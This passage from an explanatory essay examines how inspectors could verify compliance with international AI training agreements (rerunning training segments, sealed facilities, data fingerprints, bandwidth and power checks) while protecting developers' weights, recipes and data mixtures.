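A thief who copied the transcript would get the weights, the recipe and the corpus together. The developer would also have to keep the transcript until the inspection, including many copies of the weights that it might otherwise have deleted.

### Rerunning a segment of training

Suppose a developer declares a run of 100,000 training steps and has saved the weights after every 100, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. The developer gives the inspector fingerprints of the saved weights, the code and settings, and the data. The inspector picks ten segments at random, one of which runs from step 41,100 to step 41,200.

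The developer then brings the files to a sealed facility that both sides trust. Computers there recompute the fingerprints to confirm that these are the files the developer declared. They load the weights from step 41,100, train for 100 steps with the declared code and data, and compare the result with the saved weights from step 41,200. The test allows for the small random differences that chips introduce. The facility reports "pass" or "fail" and keeps no copy of the files.

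This table shows who could read each secret along the way:

| Stage | Weights | Recipe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer's staff | Developer's staff | Developer's staff |
| Declaration | Inspector gets fingerprints, and perhaps the distance between saved copies | Inspector gets fingerprints | Inspector gets fingerprints |
| Rerun | Complete copies are in the facility's computers | Code and settings are in the facility's computers | Data for the chosen segments are in the facility's computers |
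| Result | Inspector learns pass or fail | Inspector learns pass or fail | Inspector learns pass or fail, plus anything in a data sample that a person reads |

The distances between saved copies show how fast the weights were changing, which could give an expert a hint about the learning rate.

Ten of the 1,000 segments are 1 percent of the run, so checking them in a $350 million run would cost about $3.5 million in computing. If 200 segments were false, the inspector would have an 89 percent chance of picking at least one of them. But a developer that joined parts of two runs might have only one false segment, and the chance of picking it would be only 1 percent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore discusses adding cheaper tests that can cover every segment.

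Nobody has yet proved that a developer can't construct a false transcript that passes inspection. Shavit leaves this problem open and suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does when it looks for undeclared nuclear activity.

### Keeping the weights inside

Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share a sealed facility. The inspector's side supplies and runs the computers so it can trust the results. The developer's side watches the operators and controls everything that leaves. It can block radio signals, check what the screens show and search people for storage devices.

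These precautions suit weights because the files are so large. If the facility could send out only one megabyte a day, getting a file the size of Kimi K3's out would take more than 4,000 years. A pass-or-fail report reveals even less, since it carries one bit and K3's file contains about 12 trillion.

The weights are still exposed to anyone who can break the facility's security. A cheaper version would use confidential computing, chip features that hide data even from the people operating the machine. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such security technology in 2024. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for progress, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights eighth.

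Security matters most for a model that nobody can buy yet, and an agreement that required tests before release would bring such models into the testing facility. Waiting until a model was on sale would better protect its secrets, but by then any danger would have reached the public.

### Keeping the recipe out of people's heads

A sealed room protects a recipe less well, because an operator who glimpses a learning rate can remember it after leaving. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that people remember what they notice around them, while a program can be written to keep only what its job requires.

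Even pass-or-fail reports can reveal a setting if the inspector chooses the questions. Suppose there are 1,000 plausible values for the peak learning rate. An inspector who could ask "Is it above 0.0004?" and then keep halving the range would find the value with ten questions. Ten answers would reveal practically nothing about the weights.

The developer could prevent this by approving every question in advance. But Harack notes that a developer could prepare for tests it has seen, and that the tests may themselves contain secrets, such as knowledge about biological weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides instead approve a program that limits what the secret tests can do. The program might let a test run the model but not read individual weights. To protect the recipe, the program would also have to stop tests from reading the code and settings.

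The code still has to be examined, because a dishonest developer could write a program that only appears to train. It could copy the expected weights from a hidden part of the data, and the rerun would then match. Baker and colleagues propose requiring developers to arrange their code in a standard form, with separate parts for calculating the loss, working out the correction and updating the weights. Inspectors could then test most parts automatically and concentrate on the rest.

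The examiner could be a fixed program, a group of human experts or an AI system. A fixed program reveals the least, but its programmers have to anticipate every trick. Human experts can follow up anything suspicious, but they remember what they read. An AI system might do the same work and then have its memory wiped. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unclear when such systems would be reliable enough. AI systems have since become much better at this kind of work, but both sides would still have to trust the one they used.

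If human experts read the code, they could be volunteers who are physically isolated to limit what they can pass on, an option Baker and colleagues mention. The isolation would have to last until the recipe lost most of its value. Followers tend to trail the leaders by four to eight months, so each inspection could keep a volunteer isolated for several months, and some methods stay valuable for longer.

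Delaying the check is easier for the inspectors. Once the developer has handed over fingerprints of the transcript, it can't change the transcript unnoticed, so the facility could rerun the segments six months later. By then, rivals may have discovered much of the recipe themselves. But a developer that broke the rules would also have had six months to use the forbidden model.

A pass-or-fail report also protects a developer's secrets only if the developer passes. If random differences between chips made 1 in 100 honest segments fail, an honest developer with ten segments tested would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one failure. In Shavit's scheme, a failure leads to an investigation. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who get an unclear result could ask for explanations and then for more intrusive checks. The developer might then have to show its code to people to prove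 it was honest.

### What a data sample gives away

Fingerprints hide a large file well but can fail to hide a short one. If a developer divides its data among five sources in whole percentages, there are only about 4.6 million possible mixtures, and anyone with a laptop could compute the fingerprint of each one and look for a match. In the same way, if the developer reports a separate fingerprint for each document, someone with a copy of Wikipedia in the same format can find out which articles the developer used. The developer can prevent both by adding a long random number to each file before taking its fingerprint, and revealing the numbers only inside the facility.

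Anyone who reads a random sample of the training data can estimate the mixture without being shown it. If code makes up 18 percent of the text and an inspector reads 1,000 random passages of equal length, the share of code in the sample will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of the true figure. That is accurate enough to make the sample almost as useful to a rival as the table of percentages.

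Keeping the proportions of a pretraining mixture secret hardly matters, because a rival can cheaply find good ones itself. An agreement could let inspectors see the proportions if that made checks simpler. Developers would have more reason to protect the names of unusual sources and the text of costly post-training tasks. One test that Baker and colleagues suggest is to ask the developer to show where in a public dataset a passage came from. The answer would reveal the source's name to anyone who saw it. A program could instead run the test inside the facility and report only whether the passages were genuine.

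Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may also hide their data to avoid copyright claims. Promises to keep the data from competitors wouldn't satisfy a developer that was more worried about being sued.

### The confidentiality objection

Companies fear that inspections would reveal their methods to competitors, and governments fear exposing weaknesses in military or industrial systems. Scher and Thiergart, who favour international agreements on AI, concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that rerunning training requires access to code. They write that in some futures this code could be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

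The proposers reply that inspectors can check a secret without learning it. Harack cites a demonstration by Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. It showed that several organisations could inspect a program together, then run it on their private data without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks existing technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but that relying on it against a determined effort by the United States or China might be foolhardy. For state secrets, he proposes combining fingerprints with a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

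Nobody could use that system today. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect that inspectors could check rules on training in data centres within a few years, if governments made a serious effort to build the equipment and a shared facility. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, including that states would use AI for secret military work and that agreements would have to cover that work. Baker and colleagues warn that developers could probably get around the technical checks until researchers solve a list of open problems.

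The reply is strongest for weights, because both sides can measure how much data leaves a building. It is weaker for recipes, because a few numbers can reveal one, and the developer has to trust that no person or secret test has recorded them. Interviews with staff would need no new equipment, and Baker and colleagues count them among the checks that could start soonest, but an employee could reveal a training method in a sentence. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting interviews to a narrow, agreed set of questions.

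### Checks that leave the code alone

Scher and Thiergart also look for ways to avoid inspecting the code. The most promising, in their view, is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry a chatbot's answers, but not the constant stream of corrections that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Inspectors would check the cables and install cameras, and would learn nothing about the weights, recipe or mixture. But the limits might also block permitted uses that move a lot of data, such as generating video.

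Inspectors could also measure the electricity that chips use. This alone is easy to fool, because a developer might disguise training as serving customers by running it 20 percent slower. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector review the code once while recording the chips' power use, and afterwards check only that power use stays close to that record. The inspector would see the code for serving customers, which is valuable to a hosting firm, but would not need the training recipe.

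Both methods can help show that a company is not doing a large training run, but not that a permitted run used acceptable data or training methods. An agreement to stop large training runs could therefore expose fewer secrets than one that allowed them under detailed conditions.
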